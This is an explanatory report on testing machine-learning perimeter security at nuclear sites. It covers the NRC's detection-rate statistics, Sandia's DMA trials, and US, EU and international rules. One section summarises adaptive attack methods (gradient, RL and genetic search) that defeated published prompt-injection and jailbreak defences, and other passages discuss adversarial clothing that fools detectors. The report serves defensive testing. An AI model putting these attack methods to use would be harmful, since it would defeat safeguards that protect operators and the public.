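Suppose testers cross a detection zone 30 times and the system detects them every time. If its true detection rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is p³⁰. At p = 0.9 that is 0.042, so a system that detected only 90% of crossings would achieve a perfect score about 4% of the time. The lowest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a perfect score has a 5% chance:

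pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30 this gives 0.905, and for n = 35 it gives 0.918. So 30 detections in 30 trials support a claim of about 90% detection at 95% confidence, and 35 in 35 support about 92%.

| Result | Lowest detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 35 of 35 | 92% |
| 39 of 40 | 89% |
| 48 of 50 | 88% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

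The first row matters when testers divide their trials among several kinds of approach. Thirty trials split evenly among walking, running, crawling, jumping and rolling include only six of each, so a perfect score for crawling supports a rate of just 61%.

These figures apply only to the approaches tested, because the formula assumes that future intruders will resemble the testers. If all 30 testers wore ordinary clothes, the system could miss every person in a certain patterned jacket and still earn the same score. Detecting all of 299 crossings in ordinary clothes would provide no more information about the jacket than detecting all of 30.

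Including a few patterned jackets in the test doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can choose a pattern that works. If 2% of patterns fool the camera, a tester who tries 30 at random has a 55% chance of finding none that do, while an attacker who practises on a copy of the model will almost certainly find one.

### Regulatory Guide 5.44

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.44, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), describes tests that the Commission accepts for fence sensors. The design goals are a 90% probability, with 95% confidence, of detecting a person who weighs at least 35 kilograms, no more than one nuisance alarm per zone per day, and no more than one alarm without an apparent cause.

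For the 30 crossings, the guide says testers should find the most vulnerable area of each segment of the perimeter and the approach most likely to get through it. It suggests that bad weather is a particularly good time to test, and says tests should be run in a random order so that no segment always gets favourable conditions. It assumes that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable, and warns that any sensor may have design weaknesses they could exploit. A test with adversarial clothing would follow from these instructions, although the guide predates such attacks by two decades.

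The system should detect all 30 crossings. If it misses one and the testers find no fault, they can add ten more trials and accept 39 of 40. The guide's table also allows 48 of 50. These fallbacks are weaker than the stated goal. A system that detects exactly 90% of crossings would score at least 39 of 40 about 8% of the time and at least 48 of 50 about 11% of the time, so the confidence is about 92% and 89%, respectively. The extra ten trials also give a borderline system a second chance, raising its probability of passing from about 4% to 9%.

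A site can instead run one demanding test per segment each week and skip the half-yearly campaign if it records 50 detections in a year. This suits software that changes often, because a new weakness has less time to go unnoticed. But if the model changes several times during the year, each version gets only a handful of trials.

The word "detection" can also cause errors. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that the NRC uses it for what the US Department of Energy calls sensing, while the department's definition also includes assessing the alarm. A sensor that just meets the NRC goal of 90% therefore contributes less than 90% to the effectiveness calculation, because operators misjudge some alarms.

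The NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, last updated in September 2026, still lists the 1997 revision as current. In 2020 the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* called that revision technically out of date and noted that it did not account for new technologies that need different tests. A draft replacement, the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), is still not final after more than three years. It keeps the 90% goal and adds that sites should verify sensing and assessment together with the guards' response.

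### How Deliberate Motion Analytics works

The best-documented attempt to get a learned perimeter system through this process involves Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia developed with a small company, Management Sciences Inc. DMA is meant to ease the trade-off between sensitivity and nuisance alarms. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) describes a radar screen showing about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm during a brief shower.

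DMA leaves the sensors at high sensitivity and looks for purpose in what they report:

1. Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras with video analytics each report the position of anything that seems to move.
2. The software groups nearby reports and links them into possible tracks. It keeps several explanations open until later reports favour one of them.
3. It compares each track's position, speed and direction across the sensors, and estimates whether something is moving deliberately towards the site.
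4. If so, it raises an alarm and points a camera at the spot so that an operator can look.

An invented calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the odds that a given patch of movement is a person start at 1 to 10,000, and each report that fits a steady line towards the fence is three times as likely to come from a person as from grass. One report raises the odds to 3 in 10,000. Ten in a row multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes a person about six times as likely as grass. (This assumes independent reports, and a gust of wind can produce many related ones.)

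DMA decides case by case whether either sensor can raise the alarm or both must agree. If a camera is facing the sun, for example, the radar can still maintain the track. The design should make a printed pattern much less useful, but it also gives attackers a new target, the software that classifies tracks. They may try to cross without producing a track that it classifies as deliberate, even though every sensor has reported them.

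### What the DMA trials found

*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) Beyond the PIDs Fence Line* (Russell, 2021) presents the first full trial, in which Sandia combined radar and video on rough ground outside a fence. Testers walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees, and crawled on their bellies, 35 times each. The system detected all 140 crossings. Because testers used each approach 35 times, the results support the 92% figure for every approach separately.

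The evidence on nuisance alarms was much more limited. In 28 hours, the radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms and the video analytics produced 143,211, while DMA produced none. Russell said it was premature to specify a nuisance alarm rate from such a short record. He also suspected a faulty camera or an unstable tower, which would have inflated the video count.

As with detection trials, a test with no nuisance alarms only puts an upper limit on their rate. If nuisance alarms arrive independently at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in time t is e^(−rt). Setting this to 0.05 gives rt ≈ 3, so 28 hours without a nuisance alarm are compatible with up to 2.6 a day. About 72 hours without one would support the NRC's goal of one a day, but only for the weather and wildlife conditions of those three days. The guide recommends collecting data for a year after installation.

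Later trials covered more situations. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports 576 crossings for a simulated small reactor, of which 408 ran straight at the perimeter, 120 crossed its corners and 48 were diagonal. Russell estimates that such a perimeter would cost 40% less than a traditional one, partly because it needs no trenches for power and communications. Sandia has also run pilot deployments at the Monticello, Waterford and Donald C. Cook nuclear plants.

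The drone results show most clearly what fusion contributes. Sandia flew 95 flights and combined each of three radars with a receiver that listens for drones' radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25% of flights and caused no nuisance alarms.

| Radar | Detected alone | Detected with fusion | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | With fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
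| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

If the two sensors' misses were independent, letting either one raise the alarm would have detected about 42%, 66% and 85% of flights. The gains in detection are therefore close to what a second sensor would bring without sophisticated software. The software's benefit is the large cut in nuisance alarms, which an either-sensor rule would not have achieved. Even the best combination missed about one flight in eight.

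### The vulnerability assessment

The people in these trials tried to cross the zone in standard ways and did not try to exploit the algorithm. When Sandia discussed the results with the NRC in July 2024, the regulator said it would like a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed.

Russell's plan of September 2025 sets out how Sandia would do this. The team would build a test area on ungraded ground, with radar, lidar and thermal cameras watching a zone 40 metres wide. Baseline tests would first confirm that everything worked, using walkers, runners and a 12-inch aluminium sphere dragged across the ground in place of a crawler. The sphere reflects less radar energy than a person crawling on their belly, so it is a cautious substitute in radar tests. It is of little use for testing the thermal cameras, since it does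 not give off heat as a person does.

Sandia's security experts and the algorithm's developers would then look for weaknesses themselves. They would study a description of the sensors and software, suggest ways to attack or deceive them, try these out, and repeat the process using what they had learned. Next, the team would invite outsiders to do the same in March or April 2026. The plan lists NRC specialists as essential, and adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and Defense as desirable. If travel money ran short, outsiders could propose attacks by video call for Sandia staff to carry out.

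For every successful crossing, the team would establish whether the sensors or the algorithm had failed, because the remedy depends on the cause. A better radar will not help if the software discarded a good radar track. The team would repeat the baseline tests after any change to the software, in case the change had made detection worse or nuisance alarms more frequent.

This design is sound and closer to an attack by an informed adversary than anything else in the public record on perimeter systems. It has two gaps. The plan doesn't mention attacks designed against the learned parts, such as patterned clothing to fool the video analytics, though the participants were free to think of them. It also postpones the cyber analysis, because in September 2025 most of the code was still in Python, the team's development language, and Russell judged it unready for a cyber assessment. Sandia planned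 to rewrite the code in a more robust language and put it through a NIST risk management process before the assessment.

The rewrite also means that the physical tests did not examine the version of the program that plants would buy. A faithful translation should behave the same way, but only new tests can confirm this. Russell expects commercialisation to finish in September 2028, which leaves time for these tests.

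Russell's slides from April 2026 gave June as the completion date for the vulnerability assessment, but Sandia does not appear to have published any results by early December. The work may have finished on time without public results, because the plan is for a report with restricted circulation, possibly with a secret appendix, and any vulnerabilities are expected to be classified. A list showing only that the system detected test 1 and missed test 2 would be unclassified, but adding what the testers did in each could make it secret. The secrecy may also hinder repairs, because nobody at the company that wrote the code had a security clearance.

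Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the assessment found nothing, found something serious, or is late. A plant considering DMA should ask to see the restricted report through official channels, and should not count the lack of public findings in the system's favour.

Horowitz notes that DMA watches all directions at once, whereas the guide divides a perimeter into segments of up to 100 metres. The NRC will probably want each segment tested, because ground, sunlight and wind differ between them. A square site with 400-metre sides has 16 such segments, so 30 trials in each make 480 crossings. Horowitz also asks what happens if someone destroys a sensor. The loss might itself serve as an alarm, but operators would then need another way to see where the attack was coming from.

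### Attackers who adapt

The difference an informed tester can make is clearest for language models, where trials need few resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

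The difference lay in how the researchers tested. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. It is cheap and repeatable, but a defence can learn to block the list without becoming harder to attack. An adaptive attack starts from the defence in front of it and runs in a loop:

1. Propose several attacks.
2. Try them and score how close each comes to success.
3. Select the most promising.
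4. Use them to improve the next round of proposals.

The team ran this loop in four ways. One used gradients, one rewarded a language model for successful attacks so that it learned to write better ones, and one used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best attacks and varies them. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks were white-box or black-box, depending on the method.

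Spotlighting, a simple defence, marks trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching, another simple defence, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not overlook it. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defence, an optimised safety instruction called RPO, failed 98% of the time against the trained attacker and 96% of the time against the gradient method.

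The study gave its attackers large amounts of computing power because its aim was to find out whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. For scale, a well-known automated attack makes 256,000 queries to optimise a phrase of 20 tokens. The operator of a protected site also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, because the site's design basis threat describes attackers with limited resources. The study tested each defence alone, so its figures don't show how several would perform together. The figures also can't be compared between defences.

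Its main lesson still applies to cameras. If a supplier had tested the adversarially trained person detector only with clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, the supplier would have reported an excellent result.

Testers should ask for the detector's confidence scores as well as its alarms. Suppose a camera detects someone in a patterned jacket on all 30 crossings, but the pattern lowers the typical score from 0.85 to 0.52, just above the alarm threshold of 0.5. The detector looks perfect in the alarm log, but the scores show that the attack needs only slight improvement to succeed. Testers can also use the scores as feedback to improve the attack.

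### A sequence of tests

A site can combine these pieces in four stages, using each to answer a question the previous one left open. If a system fails an early stage, the site can return it to the supplier before starting the expensive ones.

| Stage | What testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Cross at the weakest places, at least 30 times for each approach, in good and bad weather | Detections, scores and nuisance alarms |
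| Informed attackers | Try published attacks, then adapt them to this system | Success rate, access, hours and queries |
| Whole system | Repeat the best attacks with operators and guards at work | Time from first movement to response |
| After each update | Repeat the baseline, the stored attacks and a short new search | Changes from the previous version |

In the second stage, the site's attacker profiles determine how much access, knowledge and time each team of testers gets. Testers can avoid many fence crossings by developing an attack on a copy of the model, but they must then try the best pattern at the real fence in fresh trials, because the score used to select it is biased upwards by luck.

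If the camera detects 12 of 30 such crossings, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 59%. In the two-camera example, with the second camera unaffected, the probability of interruption would be 0.88 at the estimate and 0.85 at the lower end of the interval, and the assessor can report both. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign shows only that the team did not find one with the access and time it had.

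The third stage needs operators because a model can change what they see. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, Sandia, 2018) proposed a filter that would log an alarm without showing it to the operator if it classified the cause as harmless with high confidence. The best version correctly classified about 93% of clips from a collection of fence footage, which is well short of what a site would want before hiding alarms. If such a filter hides a genuine alarm, even an alert operator can't correct the mistake, so testers have to check the log of hidden alarms as well as the screen.

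Operators also behave differently when they expect a test. In the NRC's simple weekly test, the tester tells the alarm station beforehand, which is sensible because an unannounced test could be dangerous at a site with armed guards, but it makes the operators' performance look better than usual. Playing recorded intrusions into the normal stream of alarms avoids that danger and keeps the test a surprise, as long as a supervisor can step in before anyone sends out a response team. The number of alarms should also be realistic, because tired operators judge alarms less accurately.

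Testing after updates is the hardest part to sustain. The NRC guide already calls for performance tests after any repair or period out of service, and a new model version should get at least the same testing, since retraining can change every output. Stored attacks can't reveal new weaknesses, so the sequence also includes a new search for attacks.

Testing both versions on the same recorded footage makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose they process 2,000 clips of people crossing and disagree on 25, with the old version right on 20 of these and the new one on five. If the versions were equally good, the chance of the old one doing at least this well would be about 0.2%. A test of 30 live crossings would almost certainly miss such a small difference. If the site can't run the full set of tests every month, it should accept fewer updates.

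### Comparison with the old equipment

A learned system that fails against an informed attacker may still be better than the conventional sensors it replaces. According to the NRC guide, an attacker may trick a microwave receiver with a false signal, and most systems that detect vibration in a fence "can be bypassed easily by a variety of methods". The guide accepts fence vibration sensors only as a supplement to another system.

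In a fair comparison, therefore, the same people cross both systems in the same weather, and informed attackers have equal time to study each. Testing the new camera against experts and the old fence sensor against ordinary walkers would favour the old equipment. Suppliers may be tempted to do the reverse, which would favour the new camera. The figures below are invented.

| | Old fence sensor | New camera system |
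|---|---|---|
| Detection of ordinary intruders | 80% | 92% |
| Detection of informed attackers | 40% | 35% |
| Nuisance alarms a day | 30 | 3 |

On these figures, the camera would detect more intruders overall unless more than about 71% of them were informed. That average is of limited use to a nuclear plant, which has to plan for informed intruders. The old sensor is slightly better against them, but its extra nuisance alarms could cancel that small advantage by tiring the operators.

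The site could keep both systems at first and let either raise the alarm. An informed attacker would then have to defeat both at once, and detection would rise to 61% if the systems fail independently, but the site would have 33 nuisance alarms a day instead of three. It could accept this for the first year, when the guide already advises collecting nuisance alarm data, and see which intrusions and test crossings each system misses before deciding whether to remove the old one.

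## What regulators and security agencies ask for

The NRC's perimeter guide gives testers a target detection rate of 90%. Official documents on AI security rarely set such a target. Most call for plans, records and controls, but leave the operator to decide how much protection is enough.

### Advice from nine agencies

The broadest advice for operators is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it is not binding. It has four principles:

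1. Understand AI, including how it can fail and how the supplier developed it, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established tool would do. Protect the plant's data and question vendors.
3. Establish governance: assign responsibilities, add AI to existing security processes, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

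The guidance names attacks including prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial inputs. It refers operators to MITRE's ATLAS for attack techniques and recommends regular red teaming, in which testers attack the system.

Its advice on human oversight is firmest for language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person can intervene, because problems may escalate before anyone notices. It recommends that staff practise running the plant without AI and check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

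Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI equipment, and plan how to bypass a failed model. For example, a camera system that filters fence alarms could fall back to showing operators every alarm. A threshold can detect a model that gets steadily worse as the seasons change, but it would miss a one-off attack with a jacket that fools the camera, because the model's measured performance would look normal until the attack.

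The guidance also warns about data leaving the site. Network diagrams and equipment lists stay valuable to attackers for years. Pressure and temperature readings are short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. Operators should find out where vendors store plant data, who can see it, and whether vendors train on it. They should also prefer designs that send data to a separate AI system without giving it a standing connection back into the plant.

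That design suits a model that predicts when a pump will wear out, since an engineer can read the forecast elsewhere, but not one that filters fence alarms, because its output has to return to the alarm station within seconds.

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) condenses the advice into six points. One is to use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, which operators have to judge for themselves. CISA's worked example, a model that predicts generator failures, sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example includes security requirements for protecting and logging the data, but no target for performance under attack.

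Operators also have to decide how many false alarms they can accept. CISA advises comparing false positives with the base rate of real events. On a fence with three nuisance alarms a day and one real intruder every five years, fewer than one alarm in 5,000 is genuine.

The advice on updates is harder to apply. CISA recommends continually refining models with new plant data, but also warns of poisoned data.

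### What the American nuclear rules cover

American nuclear power plants must follow 10 CFR 73.54, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. The July 2026 text requires "high assurance" that a plant's digital systems are safe from cyber attacks up to the design basis threat. The rule applies to systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to the support systems they depend on.

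A server that analyses fence video performs a security function, so the rule covers it even though the rule does not mention AI. The plant has to identify the server as an asset to protect, apply security controls, plan for recovery, and evaluate changes before making them.

In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule to equipment that could directly cause core damage or spent fuel sabotage, which would have excluded fence cameras. The NRC rejected the petition in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

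On a plain reading, the rule covers some attacks on a learned camera much better than others.

| Attack | Coverage under 73.54 |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file at the plant | Clear: the rule protects the integrity of software |
| The supplier delivers a retrained model with a backdoor | Partial: the plant must evaluate the change, but the rule specifies no test for backdoors |
| A contractor mislabels pictures in an office elsewhere | Indirect: the rule protects the plant's systems, not the contractor's |
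| An intruder wears a pattern that fools the detector | Unclear: this disrupts a system's operation without touching its data or software |
| An attacker practises on an identical camera | None: the camera belongs to the attacker |

Physical protection rules require a plant to detect intruders whatever they wear, so the regulatory gap on patterned clothing matters less than it seems. But the clothing may go untested if the cyber team considers it a physical problem and the guards consider it a software problem.

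Plants licensed under Part 53, a framework for new reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, can choose a different cybersecurity rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. The rule bases the level of protection on the possible consequences of an attack. It requires "reasonable assurance" and reviews by people who do not run the cybersecurity programme. It doesn't mention AI either.

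In October 2024 the NRC completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. This means the rules can accommodate AI, but not that they tell an inspector how to judge a particular model.

### The proposed American changes

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a broad revision proposed in June, would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in section 73.54. This change may have little effect by itself, because the Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean much the same in practice. An accompanying draft would cut about 19% of the controls in the main cybersecurity guide.

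The changes to physical security could matter more for cameras that use machine learning. Plants would no longer have to keep lighting at 0.2 foot-candles if other technology let them detect and assess intruders at all times. The NRC argues that modern systems have better range, accuracy and reliability than a person looking at ground lit to that level. But if an intruder wears clothing with a pattern that fools the detector, a guard may still see them, provided there is enough light. A plant that relies on software in the dark needs another way to detect intruders the software misses, such as a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

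The proposal would also cut the required tactical drills for power reactor guards from four a year to two, and require each guard to join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. This would leave fewer chances to see how guards respond when a model hides or delays an alarm.

Plants would also stop filing separate cyber event notices. No plant has ever filed one, because operators have used the general safety and security channels instead, so the lack of notices is not evidence that no attacks have happened.

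The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the changes would make plants more vulnerable to attack and are meant to save plant owners money.

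In March the NRC expected to finish its wider overhaul by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC does not appear to have published a final security rule by early December, so operators should treat the existing text as binding until they confirm otherwise.

### International principles and research

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) agreed on some ideas in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the others.

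It sorts AI uses by how much harm a failure could cause and how much the system does without human involvement. A model that suggests which alarm to open first leaves an operator time to disagree. A model that deletes alarms before anyone sees them belongs in the most demanding group if missing an intruder could cause serious harm, because nobody can check its output in time. Changing a setting could move the same camera from one group to the other.

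The regulators acknowledge that existing engineering standards were not written with AI in mind. They suggest a gap analysis, in which the operator identifies the standards that apply, finds where the AI system falls outside them, and adds safeguards to cover those gaps. They also favour the simplest technology that will do the job and several independent layers of defence. For example, a buried cable that can raise an alarm without the camera is a simple technology that adds an independent layer.

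The International Atomic Energy Agency is sponsoring research on ways to find vulnerabilities in AI at nuclear facilities, protect against them, and train staff, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to submit proposals, so operators can't yet rely on the research when buying AI. Any results would also be advisory. Nilsson (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that nuclear security is solely a national responsibility, and that the agency supports states with guidance, training and peer reviews.

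The agency's computer-security conference in May 2026 mostly clarified the problem. The VCDNP, a Vienna research centre that organised one of the panels, reports that the panellists saw verifying "black box" models as a major challenge for regulators and wanted systems that keep working when a part fails. In a separate session, Mara Zarka of the centre recommended that operators weigh the drawbacks and benefits of AI for physical and computer security together, that the groups involved set up informal channels, and that organisations train all staff on AI risks. The first recommendation would help with the patterned jacket, which falls between the two kinds of security.

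### General standards and the EU AI Act

Operators can also draw on documents written for AI in any industry. They differ mainly in what an assessor has to produce.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, lists outcomes such as knowing which AI systems an organisation has and being able to recover them. The assessor compares the organisation's current state with a target and plans how to close the gap. The profile also covers both the use of AI for defence and protection against attackers who use AI.

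NIST's control overlays, which it proposed in August 2025, are more specific. They adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI, including predictive models, language-model assistants and agents. The assessor produces a list of selected controls with evidence that each one works. US federal agencies must already apply the catalogue to most of their systems, but both the profile and the overlays are voluntary for a private utility. Because both began as drafts, a contract should cite a particular version.

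ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. It turns an earlier technical specification, which CISA's guidance recommends, into a full European standard. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and assign tasks to developers, operators and others. For each provision, an assessor has to show who did what. Many of its provisions use "shall", but they bind a company only if it claims to comply or if a contract or law requires it to. Complying with the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

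Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum success rate for attacks.

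Whether it applies to a fence camera depends partly on whether the camera is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which its preamble describes as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure. A perimeter camera could fit that description, though a supplier could argue that it serves security rather than safety. The camera would be much more likely to count as high-risk if it included remote face identification. Systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt.

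The original Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes critical infrastructure. A buyer should check the amended Act for the date that applies before assuming that a supplier already has these duties.

### Buying a video-analytics system

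Suppose a supplier offers a plant a camera system that hides alarms its model classifies as harmless, and wants to retrain the model twice a year on footage from the site. The table lists the evidence a buyer could ask for under each instrument. A US plant would have to satisfy 73.54, and the EU AI Act would normally matter only for a plant in Europe.

| Instrument | Evidence from the supplier | Evidence from the operator |
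|---|---|---|
| 73.54 (binding) | Enough technical detail for the plant to meet its own duties | Asset analysis, security controls, recovery plan, and an evaluation before each retrained model goes live |
| CISA (advice) | List of software components, where the model runs, what happens to site footage, and how to switch AI features off | Reasons for choosing AI, logs of inputs and outputs, fallback threshold, and staff training |
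| Three-country principles (advice) | Results on test data kept separate from the training data | Gap analysis, and proof that another layer works if the camera fails |
| NIST profile and overlays (voluntary) | Evidence for the controls the supplier operates | Current and target outcomes, and the selected controls |
| EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Records of data sources, cryptographic hashes that identify the model files, and security test results | Tests before use, monitoring records, and a disposal plan |
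| Article 15 (binding if the system is high-risk and the duty is in force) | Declared accuracy, and documented measures against poisoning and evasion | Under other articles, trained human oversight and retained logs |

Much of this evidence overlaps. One good record of the model's version, data and suppliers would serve several rows.

The retraining plan would expose the site, because the footage sent to the supplier shows where the cameras point and when patrols pass. The plant could require the supplier to retrain on site, or it could accept fewer updates. In either case, it would have to evaluate each new version under 73.54.

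Nothing in the table requires anyone to test this particular model by crossing the fence in clothing designed to evade it. Red teaming under CISA's advice or security testing under EN 304 223 could include such a test, but a supplier could also satisfy either by testing only the server's passwords and network ports.

### Whether compliance displaces testing

A supplier could therefore provide every document in the table for a camera that misses anyone in a certain jacket. This is the main objection to relying on such instruments. Documents cost less to produce than adaptive attacks and are easier for an inspector to check, so an organisation with a limited budget may produce only the documents. A certificate may even make things worse if managers treat it as a reason to refuse real tests.

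A single buyer usually has little power over a supplier. A plant that orders 40 cameras can ask where the training pictures came from, but the supplier may decline to answer if no other customer cares. When many buyers make the same demand, the supplier risks losing more sales by refusing. Common requirements also let buyers share costs. If an independent team charges $300,000 to attack a product thoroughly, few plants would pay for it alone, but 30 plants could split the bill at $10,000 each. (These figures are invented.) Each plant would then need to test only what differs at its own site, such as the lighting, the camera angles and the guards' response.

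Both arguments are persuasive, and they concern different parts of the purchase. Common requirements are good at getting suppliers to disclose information they would otherwise keep private, and testers need much of that information to design a strong attack. Meeting the requirements is poor evidence that the attack will fail. A buyer can use its leverage to write the tests into the contract. The contract would give testers access to the model and its confidence scores, require an adaptive attack before acceptance and after each update, set a minimum detection rate under that attack, and let the buyer reject any version that fails.
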